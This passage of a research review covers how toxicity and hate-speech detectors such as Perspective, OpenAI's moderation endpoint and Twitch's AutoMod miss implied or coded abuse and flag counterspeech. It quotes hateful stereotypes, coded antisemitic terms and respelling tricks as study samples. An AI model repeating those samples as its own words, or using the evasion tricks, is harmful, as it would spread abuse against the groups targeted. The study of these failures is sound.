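Perspective classified 63.7 percent of the tweets correctly. Its results imply that about 36 percent of the test tweets were hateful, so a program that called every tweet harmless would have done about as well. They also imply that Perspective flagged about 35 percent of the harmless tweets. The comparison favours the other detectors, which were trained on the same collection, and harmless tweets from hate groups are probably harder to recognise than ordinary ones. The low miss rates for inferiority, irony and threats may also be misleadingly low. Those kinds were rare, so the researchers added examples, including some found with a classifier trained on the same labels. They warn that examples found this way may be easier to detect.

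Condescension isn't one of the six kinds, but Lommel, Eder and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Negative Stereotypes*, studied something similar, stereotypes with no negative wording, such as "Women make good cooks". Of 200 stereotypes they sampled from an existing collection, almost 40 percent weren't negative. They wrote sentences of this kind about five groups, mixed in plain facts such as the direction in which Muslims pray, and asked members of each group which were abusive. By majority vote, the raters judged 47 percent of the basic sentences abusive. The share rose to 66 percent with "all" before the group's name and fell to 6 percent with "some". Neither word is hostile, so a detector can't distinguish these versions by looking for hostile words.

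Replacing the group with another changed the verdict 44 percent of the time, so a detector that scored every version the same would often be wrong. Lommel and colleagues found that classifiers trained on earlier collections failed to recognise this kind of abuse.

### Codes for "Jew"

Mihaljević and Steffen tested Perspective on 3,642 German posts from Telegram and Twitter, written during the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers had labelled about 19 percent of them as expressing or discussing antisemitism. Posts with explicit antisemitism had a median identity-attack score of 0.83. Posts with encoded antisemitism, which uses names like "Rothschild" or phrases like "financial elite" instead of mentioning Jews or Israel, had a median of 0.53.

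At a threshold of 0.5, a site would miss about a third of the explicit posts, more than half of the encoded posts, and more than half of those involving comparisons with the Holocaust, such as protesters against vaccination wearing yellow stars. Not all of these misses are clear mistakes, because most of the posts about Holocaust comparisons criticised them, and the encoded category includes posts that blame Bill Gates for the pandemic, which some readers would call conspiracy theories but not antisemitic.

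A second test avoids this problem because it changes only the words for Jews. The researchers took 89 explicitly antisemitic posts and replaced these words with codes, or put triple parentheses around them. The table shows how many posts had a toxicity score above 0.5.

| Version | Posts above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Original | 69 |
| Triple parentheses | 66 |
| "Zionist" | 59 |
| "Globalist" | 49 |
| "Satanist Freemason" | 76 |

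With "globalist", 20 fewer posts scored above the threshold, although readers who know the code would still read them as attacks on Jews. "Satanist Freemason" raised the count, probably because "satanist" sounds hostile. People who want to evade moderation can easily learn which words avoid high scores. Mihaljević and Steffen cite research on "Operation Google", in which far-right users replaced slurs with innocuous words in response to the project behind Perspective.

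Perspective was also bad at distinguishing support for antisemitism from criticism of it. In German, "The Holocaust did not happen" got a toxicity score of 0.13, while a sentence calling the Holocaust "unique in its contempt for humanity" got 0.79. Across the collection, posts that criticised antisemitism had a higher median score than posts that supported it.

### Lowering the threshold

A site that misses too much implied abuse can lower its threshold, but then it flags more harmless comments that mention the same groups. The comments and scores below are invented, except for the first score, which comes from the simple detector above.

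| Comment | Implied abuse? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The new Roma family next door seems nice. We've started locking the shed. | Yes | 0.14 |
| Ask the globalists who owns your newspaper. | Yes | 0.38 |
| Gay teachers are fine, just not with the little ones. | Yes | 0.46 |
| Fewer Muslims on the estate and suddenly no crime. | Yes | 0.61 |
| The Jewish bakery opens at eight. | No | 0.05 |
| Our imam helped us move house. | No | 0.25 |
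| Two gay dads run the cake stall. | No | 0.41 |
| Black women die in childbirth more often, and nobody acts. | No | 0.57 |

At Coral's default threshold of 0.8, the site publishes all eight. The results at lower thresholds are:

| Threshold | Implied abuse caught | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.1 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

If these proportions held on a site with 40 abusive comments and 400 harmless ones, a threshold of 0.3 would catch 30 of the abusive comments and flag 200 of the harmless ones.

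The German posts show the same problem in real data. When Mihaljević and Steffen added "#Juden" ("#Jews") to the end of each of the 679 posts about antisemitism, the share with a toxicity score above 0.5 rose from 49 to 68 percent. The hashtag doesn't make a post more abusive, so at that threshold the detector was partly responding to the mention of Jews. Posts that criticised antisemitism also had a higher median score than posts that supported it, so any threshold low enough to flag half of the supportive posts would flag at least half of the critical ones.

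### Adding the preceding comment

Another possible remedy is to give the detector more context. "Great argument!" is praise on its own, but it is probably sarcastic in reply to someone who has just called another editor "inherently stupid". Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues took this example from Wikipedia's talk pages in *Toxicity Detection* (2020) and tested how often such context matters. Jigsaw probably summarised this experiment in its account of its research.

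One group of crowd workers rated 250 comments without context, and another group also saw the preceding comment and the discussion's title. Their verdicts differed on only 13 comments, or 5.2 percent. The group with context judged nine of these toxic and four harmless. But that group judged only 16 comments toxic in total, so the nine were more than half. The 5.2 percent figure therefore understates how much context may matter for finding abuse. Some of the differences may be chance, since the numbers are small and the groups contained different people.

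To test detectors, the researchers had another 20,000 comments labelled, half with context and half without. Perspective's AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.82 when they gave it the preceding comment as well as the one to be scored, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Detectors they designed to use the preceding comment didn't improve consistently either. Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggest that comments whose meaning depends on context were too rare for the detectors to learn from, and too rare to affect the results much. A follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), found that detectors made larger errors on comments that depended more on context, and recommends training on collections with more of these comments.

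The preceding comment wouldn't help with the locked shed example, though, because a reader needs to know the stereotype about Roma people, and people who already know it may never mention it in their conversation.

### Training on machine-written examples

Implicit abuse is hard to collect because researchers can't find it by searching for slurs. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to generate it. For each of 13 groups, including Muslims, Native Americans and people with physical disabilities, they gathered harmless sentences from blogs and news articles and implicitly toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They gave GPT-3 a few of these at a time to imitate, then added its best results to the set of examples. The collection has 274,186 statements, about half of them meant to be toxic, and 98.2 percent contain none of the slurs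 or profanities on a word list.

For about 14,000 of the statements, they also used a hate-speech classifier to make the text harder to detect. As GPT-3 wrote, a program ranked each possible next word w by

0.5 × ln p(w) + 0.5 × ln q(w),

where p(w) is GPT-3's probability for the word and q(w) is the classifier's probability of the wrong verdict if the text continues with it. For a toxic statement, the wrong verdict is "harmless". Suppose one word has p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, and another has p = 0.2 and q = 0.6. They get −1.61 and −1.06, so the program prefers the second word, although GPT-3 considers it only half as likely.

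Three people rated each of 792 statements, and all three agreed on 55 percent of them. In a smaller test of statements meant to be toxic, raters found 68 percent of those written without the classifier's help toxic, but only 40 percent of those written with it. Using the classifier therefore often made a statement less abusive instead of just harder to detect. The training labels came from what each statement was meant to be, so many "toxic" examples were probably mislabelled.

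Even so, training on ToxiGen improved two existing detectors, HateBERT and a version of RoBERTa. The table gives their AUC before and after.

| Test collection | HateBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets from *Latent Hatred* | 0.60 → 0.67 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Social Bias Frames (social media posts) | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
| DynaHate (text written to fool detectors) | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.49 → 0.54 |
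| ToxiGen's own test set | 0.57 → 0.96 | 0.57 → 0.93 |

ToxiGen's synthetic statements may misrepresent real abuse. Most raters took 90.5 percent of them for human writing, but a sentence can sound human without resembling what abusers write. In the table, both detectors became very good at judging GPT-3's statements but remained mediocre on text by people, which suggests that the difference matters. GPT-3 also imitated a small set of examples for each group, so the collection may lack codes and insinuations that those examples didn't contain.

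Newer language models may make this worse because they often refuse to write abuse. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that synthetic abuse reflects the safety limits and biases of the model that wrote it. ToxiGen is therefore more convincing as extra training data than as a test of how well a detector handles real abuse.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

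Large language models are trained on far more text about history and stereotypes than toxicity detectors are, so they should be better at recognising implied meanings. In *Revisiting Implicitly Abusive Language Detection*, Jaremko, Gromann and Wiegand (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 on stereotypes, euphemisms such as "You would fit well in a brothel", and insulting comparisons. Besides asking whether a sentence was abusive, they asked simpler questions about it and combined the answers. For stereotypes, they classed a sentence as abusive if it described a habit instead of a single event and also portrayed the group as wrongdoers or as rejecting common values. "Muslims dislike peace" meets both conditions. Classifiers built on such answers came close to human performance on all three datasets. However, these datasets contain single sentences, many of which people wrote or selected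 to fit one type of abuse, and real comments are less uniform.

Results on ToxiGen were weaker. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on statements about six groups. In their own system, one copy of the model acted as a moderator and, when unsure, consulted another copy that had been given Wikipedia articles about the group concerned.

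| Method | Hateful statements caught | Harmless statements passed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 42% | 98% |
| Question with examples | 51% | 97% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 59% | 96% |
| Moderator with adviser | 75% | 97% |

The model flagged few harmless statements with any method, so the adviser's background knowledge seems to have improved detection without the extra false alarms that a lower threshold usually brings. The system did have an advantage, because it was given the group each statement was about. With the plain question, the model caught 75 percent of the hateful statements about Black people but only 22 percent of those about Asian people. Even the full system missed a remark that most of the people selling snacks and cleaning up at cinemas are Asian. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures aren't the limit of what language models can do.

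Switching to a different model can also replace missed abuse with false alarms, or the reverse. Kath and colleagues report that some language models label too little text as abusive, while others, trained to be cautious, label too much.

*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first sorts comments by the information needed to judge them. A small model handles comments whose meaning is plain. For comments that allude to a particular group or event, a language model writes an explanation, which a second small model uses to judge the comment. For comments that depend on missing context, a language model infers what the context might be. The system had the highest accuracy of the 12 methods compared on all four test collections, ranging from 69.6 percent on LHd, apparently the tweets from *Latent Hatred*, to 91.3 percent. A rival system had the best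 F1 on LHd, 74.0, compared with 70.4 for the best detector in 2021. The newer systems had far fewer labelled examples to learn from, but progress on this collection still looks modest.

Detectors still miss abuse phrased in friendly words. Wang and colleagues' system passed a Chinese comment that mentioned a woman's quick promotion and added that "she must really know how to communicate with male bosses". The researchers attribute the mistake to the comment's positive workplace vocabulary. The system also passed "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities", which they had labelled as hateful because it alludes to the persecution of minorities. A human moderator might also pass that sentence without knowing who wrote it and to whom.

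## What audits of commercial services measured

To audit a detector, researchers send it texts that people have labelled and compare its output with the labels. They don't need to know how the detector works, so they can test services from companies that publish almost nothing about their models. But the results depend a lot on which texts the researchers choose and which score they use as the cut-off for toxicity.

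### Testing one ability at a time

An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of text a detector gets wrong, such as quoted abuse or respelled slurs. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method from software engineering, where testers check each function of a program separately. They listed 59 abilities a hate-speech detector might need, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. They kept 29 and dropped the rest, including abilities where people disagree about the right answer, such as judging jokes.

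Eighteen of the tests consist of hateful sentences, including threats, slurs and hate with altered spelling. The other eleven consist of harmless sentences that look as much like hateful ones as possible, such as "I love immigrants" to match "I hate immigrants". Most sentences come from templates that the researchers filled with slurs or the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators labelled each sentence, and the researchers removed the few templates that caused disagreement. This left 3,728 sentences with almost undisputed labels.

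In December 2020, Röttger and colleagues ran the sentences through Perspective and used its identity-attack score with a cut-off of 0.5. The table shows Perspective's accuracy on some of the tests.

| Test | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation | "[group] are scum." | 98.6% |
| Hate with digits for letters | "[group] lives aren't worth sh1t." | 68.2% |
| Hate with a slur | "You are just a [slur] to me." | 66.0% |
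| Harmless swearing | "Sh*t, I forgot my keys" | 98.0% |
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two [group]." | 84.1% |
| Praise for a group | "[group] are great." | 54.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | (slurs used in a friendly or proud way) | 28.4% |
| Counterspeech that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." | 18.4% |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 15.6% |
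| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | 3.8% |

Over all 29 tests, Perspective recognised 89.5 percent of the hateful sentences but only 48.2 percent of the harmless ones. Its total accuracy was 76.6 percent, only 7.8 percentage points higher than a program that flagged everything would have scored. Perspective handled swearing very well, so it wasn't just reacting to rude words. It did much worse with slurs, flagging every friendly use of the n-word's in-group variant and of two forms of a homophobic slur. The harmless sentences are deliberately difficult, so these results don't imply that Perspective would flag half of all harmless comments on a real site.

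SiftNinja, a commercial detector from the company Two Hat, flagged very few sentences. As a result, it got 96.2 percent of the negated sentences right but caught only 9 percent of the hateful sentences.

Röttger and colleagues also tested for bias between groups, using 421 template sentences per group that differed only in the group's name. Perspective's accuracy was between 79.6 and 80.8 percent for all seven groups. The test can reveal bias, since a BERT model that the researchers trained for comparison got 35 percent right for women and about 70 percent for the other groups. But all seven groups are frequent targets of abuse, so a detector that scored "gay" and "Muslim" equally far above "straight" and "Christian" would pass. Perspective's even results therefore don't rule out the bias that Jigsaw had been trying to repair since 2017.

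*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages. It leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of these languages have no direct equivalents, so a service can do well on it without being tested in one of the areas where Perspective did worst in English.

### Five services on four collections

The broadest comparison of commercial services comes from Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, a separate study from the 2026 survey of how researchers used Perspective. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation service and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. They used four collections of labelled text:

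- ToxiGen, the statements that GPT-3 wrote about 13 groups (7,800 texts);
- Civil Comments, the news-site comments labelled for Jigsaw (50,000);
- HateXplain, a set of short posts by people, mostly with explicit wording (14,000);
- SBIC, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a set of posts by people that often imply a stereotype (33,000).

Each service returns scores for several categories. The researchers picked the categories that best matched each collection's labels and used the highest of those scores, apparently with a cut-off of 0.5. Each cell in the table gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate, in percent.

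| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.2 / 75.4 | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 |
| OpenAI | 5.6 / 33.2 | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 |
| Amazon | 7.2 / 51.9 | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 |
| Google | 39.1 / 35.5 | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 |
| Microsoft | 16.4 / 63.9 | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 |

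Perspective missed three quarters of the abuse in ToxiGen and flagged almost none of the harmless text. In HateXplain it caught most of the abuse but also flagged 42 percent of the harmless posts. Its performance on one dataset was therefore a poor guide to its performance on the other. OpenAI and Amazon did somewhat better overall, but every service missed at least a third of the abuse in ToxiGen and flagged at least 41 percent of the harmless posts in HateXplain.

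The 33.2 percent miss rate reported for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. When half the texts are abusive, accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two error rates, which would be 80.6 percent with this miss rate. The paper reports an accuracy of 70.3 percent, which fits a miss rate of about 54 percent. The same calculation suggests that about 59 percent of the HateXplain texts were abusive, although the paper describes all four samples as balanced. An imbalance would not affect the error rates in the table, since each rate covers only abusive or only harmless texts.

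The cut-off explains part of Perspective's result on ToxiGen. Its accuracy there was lower than Amazon's (61.6 against 70.4 percent), but its AUC was higher (0.83 against 0.79). Perspective was better at ranking abusive statements above harmless ones, but it scored most of the abusive ones below the cut-off. A site could have caught more of them by lowering the cut-off. A lower cut-off wouldn't have helped much on HateXplain, where Perspective's AUC was 0.70. Nor would it have helped much with Google's service, whose AUC on HateXplain was 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

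Google's service flagged more harmless text than any other in all four collections. On ToxiGen, it flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that Google may have chosen to flag too much rather than too little for customers with human moderators. The choice of categories may also have contributed, since some of Google's only mark a sensitive topic. Google tells customers not to depend on the scores being reliable or accurate.

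Perspective's AUC was highest on Civil Comments, at 0.97, which is consistent with the 0.97 to 0.99 that Jigsaw's documentation reports on test data. But Jigsaw had that collection labelled using its own definition of toxicity, and may have trained Perspective on some of the same comments. Perspective's AUC on the other three collections was between 0.70 and 0.83, which is probably a better guide to how well it would work for a customer with a different kind of comment section. Amazon's AUC on Civil Comments was also 0.97, but the collection is public, so Amazon could have trained on it too.

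### Which groups and words caused the errors

Hartmann and colleagues also compared scores for minority and majority groups, which HateCheck does not do. They swapped group names in 25,738 sentence pairs built from Jigsaw's templates and 9,190 built from HateXplain posts, then subtracted the minority version's score from the majority version's. A negative result means the sentence scored higher with the minority term. The average was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". An increase of 0.24 would move a harmless sentence from 0.30 to 0.54, past a cut-off of 0.5.

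Terms for LGBTQ people raised the scores of all five services on both sets of sentences. Terms for Latino people mostly got lower scores than "white" did. The researchers suspect that the training data contain too little abuse of Latino people, which would fit with how often some services missed hate against them. Amazon's service had the largest differences for Muslim and Jewish terms, but these disappeared in hateful sentences, presumably because the scores were already too high for a group's name to add much. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall.

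The researchers estimated how much each word had moved the score by masking words and scoring the text again. They did this only for misclassified texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain, but it still took over a million queries. The words that contributed most to false alarms included group names such as "queer" and "black" for Perspective and "gay", "muslim" and "christians" for OpenAI. For Google, 26 of the top 50 words contributing to false alarms were group names. In the abuse that the services missed, pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "protect" lowered the score most. Because the researchers looked only at errors, the results don't show how often the same words contributed to correct verdicts.

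Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses and sorted them by likely cause. The table gives some of these causes for the false alarms, as a percentage of each service's total.

| Flagged text | Perspective | OpenAI | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 6 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 27 |
| Descriptive statement | 16 | 12 | 16 | 35 | 9 |
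| Harmless text with a slur | 23 | 13 | 16 | 5 | 16 |
| Counterspeech | 9 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Reclaimed language | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Hateful after all | 13 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Unsure | 11 | 13 | 10 | 17 | 9 |

Perspective did better than its rivals on neutral mentions of a group, perhaps because Jigsaw had spent years adding harmless examples to its training data. The paper also says Perspective made fewer errors on descriptive statements, but in the paper's own counts Perspective's share was 16 percent, higher than OpenAI's and Microsoft's. The zero for reclaimed language doesn't contradict HateCheck, because these percentages depend on how many such texts the sample contained, and some may have been counted under slurs.

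The last two rows matter for all the error rates in the audit. When the researchers reread Perspective's false alarms, they judged 13 percent hateful and were unsure about another 11 percent. Of the misses, they judged 11 percent not hateful and were unsure about 12 percent. Almost a quarter of the errors of each kind may therefore be faults in the labels. The two coders also agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6. Even if every doubtful case were dropped, Perspective would still have flagged roughly a third of the harmless posts in HateXplain.

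### Seven systems and the same sentence

A site that switches moderation services may remove different comments even if its rules stay the same. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) measured how much seven systems differed on identical sentences. They tested Perspective, the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, and four general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

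The researchers built each hateful sentence from "All" or "Some", one of 125 groups, and one of 55 hostile phrases. Most sentences ended with a call to exclude or harm the group. This gave 958,500 hateful sentences, and the researchers added several hundred thousand positive and neutral ones.

Of the seven systems, Mistral's endpoint gave the hateful sentences the highest average score, 0.94, and Perspective gave them the lowest, 0.51. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation between the systems' average scores was more than 0.2. Sentences about Christians averaged 0.97 with Mistral's endpoint and 0.59 with Perspective. For sentences about "woke people", the averages ranged from 0.42 with OpenAI's endpoint to 0.94 with Mistral's.

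The systems disagree less about what to remove than these gaps suggest, because they use their scales differently. Judging by their output, OpenAI's endpoint flagged sentences scoring about 0.40 or higher, and Mistral's flagged those scoring about 0.63 or higher. Both would therefore flag a sentence that OpenAI's endpoint scored at 0.59 and Mistral's at 0.97. Perspective doesn't flag sentences, and its toxicity score was not meant to measure hate speech.

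Some of the differences between groups may also reflect policy instead of error. Across all systems, hateful sentences about sexual orientation averaged 0.82, and those about interest groups such as animal rights activists averaged 0.50. Many platforms' rules, like OpenAI's definition of hate, protect people based on their sexual orientation but not their membership in an interest group.

Claude and OpenAI's endpoint disagreed on positive sentences that contain a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people." When the slur was one for Black people, Claude's average scores were between 0.86 and 1.00, and those from OpenAI's endpoint were between 0.02 and 0.14. A site that switched from one to the other would get opposite results for these sentences at almost any threshold. It's not obvious which is right, since many readers would find the sentence insulting despite the praise.

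Positive sentences without slurs scored about 0.1 on average with Perspective and Mistral's endpoint, and less than 0.02 with most of the others. Perspective's highest averages included 0.60 for praise of "stupid people" and 0.26 for praise of "white nationalists". Mistral's endpoint scored praise of white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.02. Fasching and Lelkes count high scores on positive sentences as false positives, but many sites would want to remove praise of white nationalists.

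The language models could give different verdicts at the same score. The researchers asked for both a number and a yes-or-no answer, and the number at which the answer changed to yes depended on the group. For certain slurs, Claude and GPT-4o returned yes almost regardless of the number. The test sentences were built to a formula, so the findings don't show how often the systems' results would conflict on real comments.

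### A chat filter on Twitch

Twitch, a live-streaming site, offers streamers a chat filter called AutoMod. They can choose what it blocks and how strictly, but they don't train it. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), Shukla, Chong and colleagues set up private channels and had bots post more than 107,000 comments from four collections. Twitch kept banning the bots, so the researchers needed 30 developer accounts. The table shows what AutoMod blocked with its filters for discrimination and slurs at the strictest setting.

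| Collection | Hateful comments blocked | Harmless comments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (text written to fool detectors) | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| *Latent Hatred* tweets | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod let through 94 percent of the hateful tweets from *Latent Hatred*. On DynaHate, it blocked hateful and harmless comments equally often, so its decisions were no better than chance. For SBIC, the researchers counted only comments that every annotator had found offensive, so disputed labels can't explain most of the misses. Disputed labels are a bigger problem for ToxiGen, where human raters often disagreed with the intended label.

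To test how much AutoMod relied on slurs, the researchers took 110 offensive comments that it had let through and replaced the group names with slurs for the same groups. AutoMod then blocked all 110. The researchers also respelled 50 sensitive phrases, for example by adding spaces or punctuation. The share that AutoMod blocked fell from 100 percent to as little as 4 percent, depending on the method, though it still caught nearly all respellings of the most common slurs, such as the n-word.

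Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise banned words when the speaker clearly uses them in an empowering way. Shukla and colleagues tested whether AutoMod, Twitch's moderation tool, does the same. They used harmless sentences that GPT-4o wrote around 20 sensitive phrases, none of them slurs, in educational or supportive contexts. AutoMod blocked 89.5 percent of the sentences at a medium setting and 98.5 percent at the strictest, which shows that it ignored the context of these phrases. Because the researchers chose phrases that were sensitive, these rates are a poor guide to how AutoMod treats ordinary chat. It blocked 9 percent of the harmless comments in the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC).

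AutoMod also blocked the same comments regardless of the surrounding conversation. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful comments when the researchers posted them alone, and the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless ones.

### An ordinary day on Twitter

In most of these collections, at least a third of the texts are abusive, far more than on most real sites. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead sampled from all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, drawing 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and four countries where people mostly tweet in English. Three annotators labelled every tweet, and on average 0.7 percent were hateful.

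At that rate, even if Perspective had the same error rates as in its good result on Civil Comments, only about one in seven of the comments it flagged would be hateful.

Tonneau and colleagues used a measure that takes this into account, called average precision. It starts from a list of tweets in order of score, with the highest first. For each hateful tweet, it takes the share of tweets down to that point that are hateful, and then averages these shares:

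AP = (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + n/rₙ) / n,

where n is the number of hateful tweets and r₁ to rₙ are their positions in the list. If three hateful tweets are in positions 1, 4 and 10, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10) / 3, or 60 percent. The next table gives Perspective's average precision for its identity-attack score on earlier research collections, on HateCheck or its multilingual version, and on the random tweets.

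| Language | Research collections | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| French | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| German | 53.6% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 96.0% | 34.1% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 94.6% | 14.5% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% |

Perspective's average precision in English fell from 95 percent on HateCheck to 10 percent on real tweets, but the two scores can't be compared directly because average precision depends on the share of hateful texts in the dataset. A list in random order would score roughly that share, which is 69 percent for HateCheck and 0.4 percent for the English tweets. Perspective was about 1.4 times better than random order on HateCheck and about 25 times better on the tweets. The 10 percent figure is still the relevant one for a moderator, because most of the tweets near the top of the queue would not be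 hateful.

The definition of hate speech also lowered the results. Tonneau and colleagues counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate speech, and these made up 66 percent of the hate in the German sample. HateCheck's list of protected groups doesn't include political ones. In ten of the twelve samples, political attacks were more common among the missed tweets than among hateful tweets in general, and some of those misses may just reflect a narrower definition. About a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were rude but not hateful, and a site that also wanted to remove insults would not consider these errors.

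Perspective did better on the random tweets than the public hate-speech detectors in every language except German, where the best public detector was ahead by half a percentage point. In Nigeria, a detector built for Nigerian tweets scored 30.9 percent and Perspective 8.6 percent, but the study's lead researcher had also worked on that detector and used a similar definition of hate speech. All these figures are uncertain because the samples contained so few hateful tweets, only 31 in the Kenyan one and roughly 80 in the English one.

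The researchers also calculated how much work human moderators would have if they reviewed the tweets with the highest scores. With the best detector for each language or country, moderators who read 1 percent of all tweets would find only 20 to 40 percent of the hate in most samples. To find more than 80 percent, they would have to read at least 10 percent of all tweets, which in English would have been 5.1 million a day. Large platforms have private detectors and can also use reports from users, so they may need less review.

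### Newer versions and chosen thresholds

The 2024 audits are partly out of date. OpenAI has replaced the moderation model that Hartmann and colleagues tested, and Microsoft is retiring its service in favour of a successor. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors, including Perspective, the September 2024 version of OpenAI's newer model and that model's predecessor. Language models wrote all the test texts, which were about 34 groups.

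On the texts with human labels, OpenAI's old and new models both had an F1 of 0.84, and Perspective had 0.82. On a separate collection of posts written by people, the new model scored only 0.52 and Perspective 0.48. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because F1 also depends on how many of the texts are hateful, but they give no reason to think the update solved the problem. OpenAI's new model scored highest on a further set of machine-written texts, but another OpenAI model had supplied most of the labels for that set, and Becker and colleagues think this probably helped the new model.

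They also tried every possible threshold for each detector and kept the one with the highest F1. This makes all the detectors look better than they would in practice, because a customer has to choose a threshold before knowing the right answers. Detoxify's results barely changed over a wide range of thresholds. Those of Perspective and OpenAI's new model fell more steeply on either side of the best value, so a badly chosen threshold would worsen their results more.

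The threshold with the best overall F1 worked badly for texts about gay people. Perspective flagged 595 of these texts, 508 of which weren't hateful. One flagged text began "Gay people are awesome" and ended with the writer being glad to be gay. All but one of the other detectors had the same problem. The original study's results, which used different thresholds, didn't show it, so the researchers attributed the problem to their own choice of threshold. A customer who tunes a detector on all comments together could make the same mistake without noticing, unless they also count the false alarms for each group.

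## Who needs a reason, and what the law requires

When a toxicity detector wrongly flags a comment, it gives the same number to everyone concerned, though they have different needs. The comment's author may want to correct it or appeal, and a moderator may have to check the flag. The platform needs to find and fix other errors of the same kind, and a regulator or researcher may want to audit the whole system.

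### One wrongly flagged comment

Suppose a father posts this comment under an article about adoption: "I'm gay, and I'm tired of hearing that people like me are a danger to children." The comment is counterspeech, but a toxicity detector scores it 0.87, and the site removes everything above 0.8. Now suppose the site had used a system that also gave a reason: the comment breaks rule 3, which bans attacks on protected groups, because it attacks gay people with the words "people like me are a danger to children". That reason is wrong, because the father rejects the claim, but people can check it.

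| Who | With "0.87" | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Can insist that the comment isn't toxic, or guess which words to change | Can point out that he was rejecting the claim, or make that clearer |
| Moderator | Has to work out what might be wrong with the comment | Can check whether the comment attacks gay people |
| Platform | Can count the flags that moderators overturn | Can search for other flags under rule 3 where the author was answering an attack |
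| Regulator or researcher | Can estimate error rates by having people label a sample | Can also check whether the site applied its own rule correctly |

The score alone helps the commenter least. If he deletes "I'm gay, and", the comment's score may drop below the threshold, but readers won't know that he is talking about himself. The moderator has less need of a reason, because a comment this short takes seconds to read. A reason would help more with a long comment, or with a code the moderator doesn't know, though a wrong reason could mislead a moderator who trusts it. Researchers can do a lot without reasons, as the audits of commercial services show.

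To repair the detector, the platform also needs a faithful explanation, one that reports what caused the score. The detector may have given the comment a high score because of the word "gay", which the reason doesn't mention. The others may not need a faithful explanation. For his appeal, the father only has to show that his comment doesn't break rule 3.

### Automated removals at Meta

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has reviewed several cases where these needs were not met. In October 2020, an automated system removed a Brazilian user's Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, although Meta's rules allowed nudity for that purpose. Meta restored the post after the board took up the case. The board recommended that Meta tell users when automation has removed their content, and let them appeal to a human in nudity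 cases.

In another early case, the board agreed with the removal of a post that insulted Azerbaijanis, but it criticised the notice. Meta had told the user that the post broke its hate-speech rules, but not that the problem was a slur. The board recommended that Meta always name the specific rule.

Human review doesn't always correct a machine's mistake. In 2021, an Indigenous artist posted a picture of an artwork about the abuse of Indigenous children in Canadian boarding schools. The artwork's title quoted "Kill the Indian, save the man", an old slogan for forced assimilation. Meta's automated systems flagged the post as possible hate speech, one reviewer removed it, and a second rejected the artist's appeal. Meta's Oversight Board overturned the decision and described the post as counterspeech.

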